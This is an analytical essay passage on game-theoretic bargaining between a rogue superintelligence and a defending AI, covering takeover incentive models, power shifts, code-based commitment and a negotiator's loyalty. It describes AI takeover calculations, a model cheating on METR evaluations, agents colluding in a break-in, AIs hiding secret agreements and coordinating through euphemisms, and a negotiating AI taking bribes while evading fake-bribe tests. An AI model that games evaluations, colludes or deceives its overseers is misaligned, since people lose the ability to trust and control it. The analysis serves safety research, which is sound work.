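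The condition is the same in both cases. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything this year, s what it can get each year afterwards, and T what it can take each year without ruining production. Let δ be the value it puts on next year's income relative to this year's. It holds back if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, s is 1 and T is 4, the AI holds back if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because it doesn't age and can keep backups, so most of its life is still ahead.

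In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in people's future. People respond by producing only enough zinc for their own needs, which leaves no surplus to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, and it does so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery.

Thompson concludes that full predation happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. In his second and third cases, nobody has to negotiate or trust a promise, because the AI restrains itself for its own benefit.

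The argument is weakest where it assumes that the AI will keep wanting what people produce. Thompson argues that it would, even if it were better than people at mining, for the same reason that Salib and Goldstein's lawyer pays an accountant. But in his example the AI can't replace people. Suppose it could clear them off the land and install robots that gave it 5 a year. It would get 10 this year and 5 every year after that, compared with 4 a year from taxing people, so it would prefer the robots however patient it was. A patient AI would even accept lower returns for a few years while it built them.

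Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might poison them as a side effect of its work. He suggests people could bribe it to be more careful, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

Even where the argument works, it guarantees people little. Thompson says the third case also covers slavery, and that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy and educated because they would produce more. This is better than extinction, but few people would call it a settlement. Still, the value of human work could widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If a war would destroy human work worth 5% of everything the AI wants, then c is at least 0.05, and people can ask for up to 5% even from an AI that is certain to win. They lose this advantage once machines can do the work.

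### A model in which nobody can bargain

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In his model, a misaligned AI earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs. While people control it, they shut it down with probability h in each period. It can escape this risk by taking over, which always succeeds, but it loses C in reward by doing so. It values each period's reward at a fraction g of the previous period's.

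If the AI complies for as long as people let it run, its expected reward is

1 / (1 − g(1 − h)).

If it takes over at once, it gets

g / (1 − g) − C.

With g = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of h = 1%, complying is worth about 50.25 periods of reward and taking over is worth 99 − C, so the AI should take over whenever C is less than 48.75. For a less patient AI with g = 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the threshold falls to about 3.7. An AI with g = 0.5 and a 50% risk of shutdown wouldn't take over even if C were zero.

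Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Thompson's patient AI leaves people enough to go on producing, because it wants their zinc next year. Saklakov's patient AI earns the same reward with or without people's help, so people matter to it only as a threat to its existence. A real superintelligence might have reason both to keep people producing and to remove the threat they pose, and which reason was stronger would affect whether it preferred a deal to fighting.

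Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If both sides know that the AI would lose nothing by taking over, people expect an attack and shut it down first, so he finds no stable peace. He proposes building AIs that would be worse off if they took over, mainly because their values forbid it. He warns that checking this might take an impractical amount of computation.

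In Saklakov's model, as in Salib and Goldstein's matrix, the two sides can attack or hold back, but they can't divide anything. If they could, Saklakov's numbers would leave room for a deal. Suppose the AI loses 1 in carrying out a takeover, which leaves the takeover worth 98 to it. If people could credibly promise to cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to below about 0.02% per period, the AI would do better by complying. They could also keep the 1% risk and offer the AI a little under twice its present reward. Either offer might be dangerous or require people to give up a lot, but both show that conflict isn't inevitable just because the AI gains by attacking an opponent who makes no offer.

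This result also depends on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need about a 52% chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile in this example, so a defending AI that cut its chances to 50% would keep the peace. Saklakov says that he leaves out failure for simplicity, and that his model has only one AI and one human authority. However, his AI gains no extra resources by taking over, and a real one probably would. Keeping the peace would then take larger concessions to the AI than these figures suggest.

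### How the sides can miss a deal that exists

So far, both sides have known how strong the rogue AI is. If they disagree about its strength, they can miss a deal that exists, as the customer and the builder did over the hidden witness. In the first case in the table, the rogue AI won't accept less than 0.5, but people who believe p is only 0.2 won't offer more than 0.4.

Fearon argues that perfectly rational opponents with the same information would agree on p, the probability that a given side wins, so a lasting disagreement must come from private information. He treats the difficulty of reasoning about a complicated world as a separate matter. With a superintelligence, that difficulty could matter as much as private information. People might see all the same facts as the AI and still not understand why it would win. A defending AI that could follow the reasoning would help, if people believed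 it.

Private information can cause a war even when the side that lacks it reasons perfectly. Suppose the rogue AI is either strong, with a 0.8 probability of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 probability. It knows which, but the defending AI thinks the two are equally likely. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute, so a strong rogue AI will accept a share of 0.7 or more, and a weak one will accept 0.2 or more. The defending AI can make only one offer.

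If the defending AI offers the rogue AI a share of 0.7, the rogue AI accepts whether it is strong or weak, and people keep 0.3. If the offer is 0.2, a weak rogue AI accepts and people keep 0.8, but a strong one fights and people can expect 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1. People's average share from the low offer is therefore (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.3 they keep with the high offer. The defending AI should make the low offer and accept a 50% chance of war. If war comes, both sides will have missed a deal they preferred to fighting, because people and a strong rogue AI would both have been better off if the rogue AI had received any share between 0.7 and 0.9.

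The high offer is better only when the rogue AI is more than about 71% likely to be strong. People who dislike risk would switch to it at a lower probability. If they valued their share at its square root, as the AI did in the earlier example, the high offer would be worth about 0.55 to them and gambling on the low offer about 0.50. They would avoid war by making the high offer, but they would give 70% of everything to an opponent that might have settled for 20%.

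In this example, whether a war starts depends on a fact that the defending AI can't see. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues from this kind of uncertainty that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Even a very good theory of bargaining might therefore be unable to predict whether talks with a rogue AI would succeed.

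The rogue AI's claim to be strong would be no more convincing than the customer's word about her witness. Fearon shows that in his model, statements that a weak side could make as easily as a strong one don't change the outcome. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

An action is a more convincing sign of strength if a weaker opponent wouldn't dare to take it. Governments mobilise troops for this reason, and a rogue AI might black out a city to show what it could do. But such actions can start a war, and people who had just lost their electricity might be less willing to bargain.

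Sometimes the strong side can't reveal its strength without losing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies. According to Fearon, they might have avoided the war by convincing the Russians that Japan's chances were that good, but the Russians had no reason to believe claims alone, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Similarly, a rogue AI that relied on an undiscovered flaw in power station software couldn't prove that the flaw existed without helping people to fix it.

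A rogue AI might prefer to look weak, too. It would get a worse offer, but people might leave it alone while it grew.

### Measuring an AI's strength

It is hard to measure what an AI can do even when its makers help. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version with the safety restrictions removed.

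The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted partial work that secretly revealed how METR would test the result. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for the long tasks.

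The highest of these estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Whether cheating should count depends on what the estimate is used for. A model that gets the answer by breaking into the test has failed at the task, but it has shown a skill useful in a conflict.

METR still concluded, from other test results and the general trend, that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. But a defending AI would have to estimate the probability of winning a war, which a time horizon for software tasks doesn't measure. Its opponent would be more capable and have a reason to hide its abilities, and the defending AI couldn't run it through a series of tests first.

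### Secret talks between delegates

One proposed remedy would let the two sides negotiate using secret information without revealing it to each other. Each side would create an AI delegate that it trusted and send it into a sealed computing environment. The delegates would share the information they needed, such as the rogue AI's plans and people's defences, and try to agree on terms. Only the result would leave the environment, ideally with a commitment to carry it out. Both sides would then destroy the environment and erase the delegates' memories.

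In the example above, the delegates would discover whether the rogue AI was strong or weak. If they split the gains from peace equally, a strong one would get 0.8 and a weak one 0.3. People would keep 0.2 or 0.7, an average of 0.45, which is the same average they could expect from making the low offer and risking war. The rogue AI would therefore get the whole saving from avoiding war. People would still prefer the sealed talks if they disliked risk or expected their delegate to win more than half of the gains.

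If the rogue AI accepted 0.3, anyone who saw the result would also learn that it was weak. That might not matter much if the AI still hid where its copies were running, because people would do worse by attacking than by keeping the deal.

A bigger problem is that secrecy doesn't make anyone honest. The rogue AI could send a delegate that sincerely believed in weapons that didn't exist. People's delegate would need to check the claims from inside the sealed environment, perhaps by examining the rogue AI's weights or testing an attack on a copy of the power grid's software. People would also have to build an environment that a superintelligence couldn't send messages out of, or trust the defending AI to build it. The proposal's supporters call it ambitious and say the details would be hard to get right.

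### Disclosing only to those who won't exploit it

Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), two researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, work out a more exact version of this idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. They begin with two countries close to war over some territory. The first offers a division, but it doesn't know whether the second country's army is strong or weak. The second country also has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. The first country won't attack one at random, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong place than it would gain by choosing the right one.

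The second country could admit inspectors to prove that its army is strong. This would often solve the problem, because strong countries would admit inspectors to get better terms, and a country that refused would look weak. But here the inspectors would also discover the vulnerable spot. A strong country might therefore refuse, and if the first country thinks strength is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and the two go to war.

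A strong rogue AI would face the same difficulty. In the example with p = 0.8, it expects 0.7 from fighting and might get 0.8 if it could prove its strength, so proof is worth 0.1 to it. If the inspection that proved its strength also showed people how to harm it enough to lower its payoff by 0.15, it would rather fight.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each side hand its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before revealing anything. The second country's device lets the inspectors in only if the first country's device will offer the agreed division and leave the vulnerable spot alone. If the first country submits any other device, it learns nothing and is punished. Neither country then gains by submitting a different device, so the arrangement is stable.

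Devices that disclose information conditionally can provably support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could get while being punished, including outcomes without wasteful war. Earlier designs disclosed information unconditionally, which left the disclosing side open to exploitation.

The proof shows what is possible under strong assumptions. The sides can stay silent, but anything they disclose must be true, and they must be able to bind themselves to their devices. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that current systems don't have these abilities, and they describe their result as an upper bound on how well very transparent agents could cooperate. The result doesn't guarantee cooperation. The same game can have many stable outcomes, some bad, and the devices in the basic proof work together only if both sides choose a matching set.

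A rogue AI could satisfy part of the honesty assumption by demonstrating a weapon, which would prove that it has one. Proving that it has no hidden copies would be far harder, but the example only requires a strong rogue AI to prove its strength. The commitment on the human side looks harder. If the rogue AI's strength came from flaws in the world's software, people would have to bind themselves not to repair the flaws it had just shown them.

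## Whether the AIs could trust each other's promises

Even if the two sides knew exactly how strong each was, they might still fail to agree, because their strength could change. Political scientists call such a change a power shift. A deal reflects what each side could win by fighting at the time of the deal, so a side that grows stronger afterwards has a reason to reopen it.

Suppose the rogue AI would win a war with probability 0.4 today but 0.9 next month, because it is copying itself onto more and more computers. War also does each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake. Today both sides prefer any deal that gives the rogue AI between 0.3 and 0.5 to war, so they might agree on 0.4 and leave people with 0.6. But next month the rogue AI will expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it can insist on at least that much, leaving people with 0.2 at most. If the defending AI attacks now, people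 can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it should attack, although both sides would do better if the rogue AI took 0.4 and never asked for more.

The rogue AI would willingly promise not to reopen the deal, since it expects only 0.3 from a war today. People would like to believe the promise, but nothing would make the rogue AI keep it next month. This problem arises even though nobody in the example has lied or misjudged anyone's strength. States can face the same problem. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states may want the rising one to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may then start a preventive war.

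Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down if power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.5 and the saving is 0.2. If the rogue AI's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.55, it could insist on only 0.45 next month. People could then keep up to 0.55 by waiting, which is better than the 0.5 they expect from fighting.

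The rogue AI could try to compensate people in advance. Suppose the two sides are dividing something that produces the same benefits every month for ten months, and the rogue AI lets people have all of the first month's benefits. People would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 months' worth of benefits, compared with 10 × 0.5 = 5 from fighting immediately. They could also take the first month's benefits and attack on the last day of that month, so the rogue AI would have to trust them too.

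Power could shift in the other direction. If a government were about to finish a much stronger defending AI, the rogue AI would be the declining side and would have a reason to attack first. A large advantage from striking first can have the same effect even if neither side is growing stronger, because a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike. Suppose surprise adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, so that the rogue AI would win with probability 0.55 if it attacked first and 0.25 if it were attacked. It could then expect 0.45 from attacking, and people could expect 0.65. These add up to 1.1, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from striking first. Surprise might matter a great deal in a conflict between AIs, because an attack through a software flaw works best before anyone has discovered and repaired it.

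### Why an AI's power might shift quickly

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI. He expects unusually large power shifts because AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and might eventually improve themselves. His argument, like his and Salib's case for AI rights, is about AIs roughly as powerful as people. It therefore applies to a rogue superintelligence only while people, or their defending AI, can still do it serious damage.

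Some concessions would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are giving the AI a right to improve itself, which would make it stronger, and giving humans an off switch, which would make it weaker. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift power somewhat.

Fearon's later work suggests that limited concessions might avoid a war after all. In a model that Powell examines, two states bargain over territory that also provides military strength. If each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight. One side keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps giving way because it would do no better by fighting. But war can follow if gaining a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. When Powell changed the model so that war always destroys a fixed fraction of what is at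 stake, only a fairly large jump in the odds made war certain. If war destroys 20%, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

The AIs might therefore be able to negotiate over a few more computer chips, but probably not over an off switch that would completely disable the rogue AI. This kind of peace also leaves the side that keeps conceding no better off than if it had fought.

### Other reasons for failing to agree

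Goldstein also thinks AIs and people are unusually likely to disagree about who would win. They have no past wars with each other to learn from, and they may draw different conclusions from the same data. Some leaders may refuse to believe that an AI could be more than a docile tool. They would in effect put their chance of victory at 1 and see no reason to bargain. A defending AI might agree with the rogue AI about the odds more easily than a cabinet would, but it would then have to convince the cabinet.

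His third cause of war concerns the limits that enemies sometimes observe while they fight, such as sparing cities. Suppose each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Enemies who can't negotiate openly often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

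These limits usually depend on some symmetry, and Goldstein thinks a war with AIs would have little. Human armies spare each other's civilians partly because each has its own to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry, perhaps by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a price list, which here might match each human city to a cluster of computers.

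Two AIs would both have data centres, power supplies and copies of themselves to protect, so they might easily agree not to attack any of these. But such an agreement wouldn't necessarily protect people.

### Promises written in code

States have to judge each other's promises by past behaviour and present interests. AIs might do better because one program can read another's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how this could make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma.

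Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Both players therefore defect in the ordinary game, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, and each gets 0.

Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Tennenholtz's program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

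Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, the same method can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. That includes the peaceful deal in the power-shift example, but only if the AIs commit in time. Today the defending AI can punish a refusal by attacking, which would leave the rogue AI with an expected 0.3, so the rogue AI does better by submitting a program that commits it to accepting 0.4 from now on. Next month it could expect 0.8 from fighting, so it would have no reason to submit such a program.

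Comparing texts is a fragile way to cooperate, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single irrelevant comment in one copy would make the two programs defect against each other. Two AIs built by different companies would never be exact copies, so they would need a way to recognise a trustworthy program that looked nothing like their own.

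### Proofs of cooperation

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. The simplest, FairBot, reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

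Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is harder to see, because each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will go first, which could leave both searching in vain and defecting. They cooperate because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. A system of proof can't generally prove that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for a particular statement, then it can prove the statement itself.

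Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose this statement had a proof. Each FairBot would then be able to prove that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate, and the statement would be true.
2. Step 1 relies only on how the programs work, so the system can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself.
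4. Both FairBots find a proof that the other cooperates, and they cooperate.

The theorem concerns searches of unlimited length, but a version of it holds for programs that only check proofs up to a large enough maximum length. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different proof systems. If AIs could reason about each other in this way, they could replace "cooperate" with "keep to the agreed division" and bind themselves to a deal without a court.

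FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. If a rogue AI reasoned like PrudentBot, people would gain nothing by promising to hold back no matter what the AI did. They would have to show that they would fight if it broke the deal.

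A program that trusts its opponent by default can also be exploited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that FairBot defects against a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, when both have a limited search. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so FairBot must be the one that defects, and the more trusting program loses. This happens however long the two programs search, at least in the proof system the paper uses.

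A program may also be willing to cooperate but unable to show it. If it cooperates only because its search for some other proof has failed, its opponent has to prove that the search failed, and nobody knows whether that proof would be short enough to find. Two AIs might therefore miss a deal that both would have kept.

Programs can avoid proofs by running each other instead. If each program always ran the other, they would go on forever, because each copy would run another copy. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent against itself and copies what the opponent does. If that probability were 1%, two such programs would run about 100 nested copies on average before one cooperated unconditionally, and every copy above it would then cooperate too. Cooper, Oesterheld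 and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and find programs of this type more robust, because they treat opponents that act alike the same way.

### When the opponent is a neural network

FairBot is a few lines long, and its code specifies when it will cooperate. But a modern AI is a neural network, and nobody knows how to use a large network's weights to prove that it will keep a promise in a situation it has never encountered. A superintelligence might be able to, but nobody has shown that such proofs exist or would be short enough to find.

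Running a copy of the opponent doesn't require anyone to understand how the opponent works, so this method suits neural networks better. The defending AI could put a copy of the rogue AI in the situation expected next month and see whether it kept the deal. This would work only if the copy believed the situation was real. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that tests deter bad behaviour only if the AI can't distinguish them from the real interaction. The defending AI would also be running a superintelligence on its own computers, which might be what the rogue AI wanted.

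In Tennenholtz's model, two players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs both. A rogue AI would instead send its code over a network, and the defending AI couldn't be sure that this was the code the rogue AI was running. Even the shared computer only works out which action each program chooses and doesn't necessarily carry it out. Something else would have to make sure that a rogue AI whose program chose "withdraw from the power grid" actually withdrew.

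Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent, the only stable outcomes with fixed programs are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. Even if the opponent learned a great deal about the program, this wouldn't help unless it learned something about what the program would do.

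Hidden copies cause the same difficulty. The rogue AI could show the defending AI a copy that sincerely intended to keep the deal, while another copy running on a stolen server did not. An AI might also keep its promise but later alter itself, or build a successor that had never promised anything. This can't happen in the formal games, because each player submits one program and the program makes one choice. A peace treaty would have to bind every copy and successor for as long as it lasted.

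The rogue AI could avoid some of these difficulties by handing over part of its power to a simple program that both sides could read. For example, a program of a few hundred lines might control a data centre and grant access only after the rogue AI had returned a power grid. Both AIs might be able to prove what such a program would do, even if neither could prove anything about the other. But the program could guarantee only what it physically controlled, not what the rogue AI did elsewhere.

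### Experiments with visible code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that could read each other's code. They tested how well leading models could predict and classify strategies written as code. They also studied what models wrote when they played in pairs, how they revised their programs over repeated games, and how well the programs did in simulated evolution. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. The deception suggests that being able to read an opponent's code isn't enough for trust, since the reader also has to understand what the code will do.

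Duclaux and colleagues used formal programs instead of language models, so they could prove how nearly every pair would play. They chose eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and the FairBot with a limited search. The payoffs were the same as in the example above. With fully visible code, the equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they always defect and get 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which the players choose their programs at random, and they both cooperate 11 times out of 18 and get 1.5 each on average.

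The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population of the eight programs ended in full cooperation, whatever mixture it started from. With ten programs, 97.5% did. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight depend on the unsolved question about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

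They also tested programs that had only partial information about their opponents. Each program received a list of possible opponents, with a probability for each. It cooperated if the combined probability of those it was willing to cooperate with was high enough. A program that required 80%, for example, would cooperate when it was 90% sure, and its opponent could exploit it in the remaining cases. At every threshold they tried, more information generally led to more cooperation, with small exceptions when the programs knew very little.

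These results support the idea that visibility helps, but the setting favours cooperation. The programs can't lie about their code, they face one simple choice, and neither grows stronger than the other. A rogue AI could also choose from far more than eight strategies.

Real AI agents have cooperated without anything like these proofs. Duclaux and colleagues mention the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in, some of which ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Agents as similar as these may not need to inspect each other's code, because each can guess what the others will do. A rogue AI and a defending AI from different companies, with different goals, would have less reason to expect cooperation from each other.

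### A model in which promises are always credible

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni, who also co-wrote the earlier work on conditional disclosure, builds on Tennenholtz's idea but drops several of its assumptions. In this model, the AIs don't have to choose their programs at the same moment, their abilities can change, and they may not be able to read each other's source code.

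The model has two phases. In the first, each AI can bind itself to limits on how it will later bargain, for instance by promising never to accept less than half. It can also open or close channels through which it learns what the other has promised, or spend the time preparing. The phase ends when each AI knows which program the other has committed to. In the second, each AI's program outputs a demand and a plan for what to do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the prize. If they are incompatible, as when one AI demands 50% and the other 70%, each carries out its plan, which may mean fighting.

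The programs can respond to each other. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that its opponent would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. An AI can also make a partial commitment early, perhaps by leaving later decisions to a successor with certain goals, and work out the details once it knows more.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. He says both assumptions will probably fail for real AIs, but he doesn't expect this to make a qualitative difference to what he sees as the most promising ways of preventing conflict between AIs. These are safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave none of them worse off.

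This defence is reasonable if the aim is to compare such changes, but it is much less convincing as a guide to whether people should trust a rogue superintelligence. In the power-shift example, the defending AI attacks only because the rogue AI cannot credibly promise to keep to 0.4. DiGiovanni's assumption removes that problem. He also doesn't argue in detail for his expectation about the interventions.

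The model shows that credible promises wouldn't guarantee peace. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs correctly predict each other's commitments or reach an equilibrium. Two AIs that always kept their word could still bind themselves to incompatible demands, especially if each hurried to commit first, and they would then have to carry out their threats.

### Substitutes for trust

If neither AI can prove that it will keep its promises, the two sides can try to ensure that each gains more by keeping them than by breaking them. The simplest way is to exchange things in stages. Suppose the rogue AI holds ten regional power grids and people offer it the use of ten data centres, one for each grid. In each handover, the side that receives gains 3 and the side that gives loses 1, so a completed swap leaves each side better off by 2. If one side takes without giving, it gains 3, but the exchange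 ends. That is a poor choice in the first round, because completing all ten swaps would gain it 20.

But in the tenth round, cheating brings 3 instead of 2 and puts no later swaps at risk. If both sides foresee this, neither will hand over anything in that round. The ninth round then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The two sides can avoid this by leaving the number of rounds open, for example by exchanging electricity for computing time month by month. With these numbers, each side gains more by keeping the deal than by cheating as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. A rogue AI that expected to be far stronger next month might think the chance was lower than that, and computing time would help it grow.

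In earlier centuries, rulers sometimes secured a treaty by giving hostages. Goldstein thinks people would have no AI hostages to hold, and a copy of the rogue AI would be a poor hostage, since the AI could make another. A hostage would have to be something it couldn't replace, such as a large stock of advanced chips. In the power-shift example, the rogue AI would gain 0.4 next month by fighting for 0.8 instead of keeping to its agreed 0.4. It would therefore need to hand over something it values at 0.4 or more, as much as its whole agreed share. People would also need to be able to destroy the hostage next month, when they would be much weaker.

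Another approach is to stop the power shift itself. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AIs become more capable and preventing them from improving each other. In the example, people could expect to do at least as well by waiting as by attacking if the rogue AI asked for no more than it could get by fighting and inspectors kept its chance of winning below 0.6. Inspectors could do this by counting chips and measuring each data centre's electricity use, without having to understand the AI's mind. But they could only inspect computers they knew about. An AI that had spread across stolen machines would have to reveal where it was running, which would show its opponent where to attack.

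Inspections would also have to continue for as long as the AI remained dangerous. Powell describes a separate cause of war in which a state decides that one attempt to remove a threat would cost less than deterring it forever. People might accept expensive inspections during the emergency and then, after twenty quiet years, wonder whether they could get rid of the rogue AI instead. The rogue AI would have to consider this before agreeing to inspections.

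The most ambitious substitute is an enforcer that the two AIs build together, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*. It would do the job of Tennenholtz's shared computer and also carry out the result. If the enforcer controlled most of the world's chips and weapons, it wouldn't matter whether the rogue AI later wanted to reopen the deal. Both AIs could inspect the design before handing over any power. This should be easier than inspecting each other, because they could make the enforcer as simple to check as possible. The two AIs in the AI Futures Project's later story use a related method, merging so that neither can act without the other.

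But an enforcer takes time to build. In *AI 2027*, replacing the chips takes several months, while in the power-shift example the rogue AI becomes almost unbeatable in one month. The two sides would first have to stop the rogue AI's growth, probably by exchanging small concessions and letting inspectors count whatever hardware they could find. They would also need to be sure that no large force remained outside the enforcer's control.

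People probably couldn't tell whether the enforcer's code contained a second, secret agreement, like the one in *AI 2027*. They would have to rely on the defending AI to find out.

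## Whether the defending AI would stay loyal

To find a secret agreement in the enforcer's code, the defending AI would have to understand code that a superintelligence had helped to write, so it would have to be close to a superintelligence itself. If people knew how to make such an AI loyal, they would have solved much of the alignment problem and could probably have stopped the rogue AI from going wrong. Without that knowledge, they would be negotiating through an AI they couldn't trust.

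There are some ways around this dilemma. One company might learn to align its AIs while a less careful competitor doesn't, as happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Researchers might also find a way to align AIs after the rogue AI has escaped. A negotiator has a narrower job than an AI that runs an economy, so it might only need to stay loyal on this task, for a few weeks, under close supervision. But the task would strain its loyalty unusually hard, because the rogue AI could offer it more than anyone else had.

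### What the rogue AI could offer

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Problems arise when the two want different things and the agent knows more. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns only $200 by getting the seller another $10,000, so she may advise him to accept an offer she could have improved. The seller can't easily tell, because he hired her for knowledge he lacks.

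A negotiating AI could cheat people in a similar way. In the earlier example, the rogue AI is either strong or weak, and an equal split of the gains from peace leaves people with 0.2 of everything if it is strong and 0.7 if it is weak. Suppose the defending AI discovers that the rogue AI is weak but reports that it is strong. People accept 0.2, and the rogue AI gets 0.8 instead of 0.3. It could give the defending AI any amount less than 0.5 for the lie and still gain. People couldn't detect the lie from the deal alone, because an honest negotiator facing a strong opponent would bring back the same deal.

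Suppose the bribe is worth b to the negotiator, the rogue AI would really pay it with probability k, and people discover the betrayal in time to stop it with probability f. The negotiator gets w if it stays loyal and nothing if people catch it. If it is selfish, it should take the bribe when

(1 − f) × k × b > w.

With b = 0.25, k = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the left side is 0.1, so people would have to pay the negotiator a tenth of everything to keep it honest. If they could catch it 90% of the time, 1.25% would be enough. The two sides need credible commitment for a treaty, but it also makes bribery easier, because a rogue AI that can prove it will keep a treaty can probably also prove that it will pay a bribe. That would raise k to 1 and double the payment needed to keep the negotiator honest.

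A negotiator that wanted only what people want would not want a share for itself, but the rogue AI could tempt it with better terms for people. It might offer humanity another tenth of everything if the negotiator hid one clause that the government would reject. An AI loyal to people's interests might agree, while one loyal to its instructions would refuse. It would be hard to tell an AI that deceived people for their own good from one that had betrayed them, so people would have to decide beforehand which kind of loyalty they wanted.

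### What people could check

People could test the negotiator by offering it fake bribes and checking whether it reported them. If it reported all 100 out of 100 and couldn't tell them from real ones, people could be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 3% of such offers. But a real offer might look quite different, because no tester could prove that they had half of everything to give away. A negotiator clever enough to detect a superintelligence's tricks would presumably also recognize the fake bribes.

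People could also insist on approving every concession. This would stop the negotiator from giving anything away on its own, but people would still base their decisions on what it told them. They could read every message between the two AIs, though in *AI 2027* the AIs may reach an understanding through euphemisms, and no human could confirm that they had. A less capable negotiator would be easier to supervise but also easier for the rogue AI to outwit.

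### Loyal but outwitted

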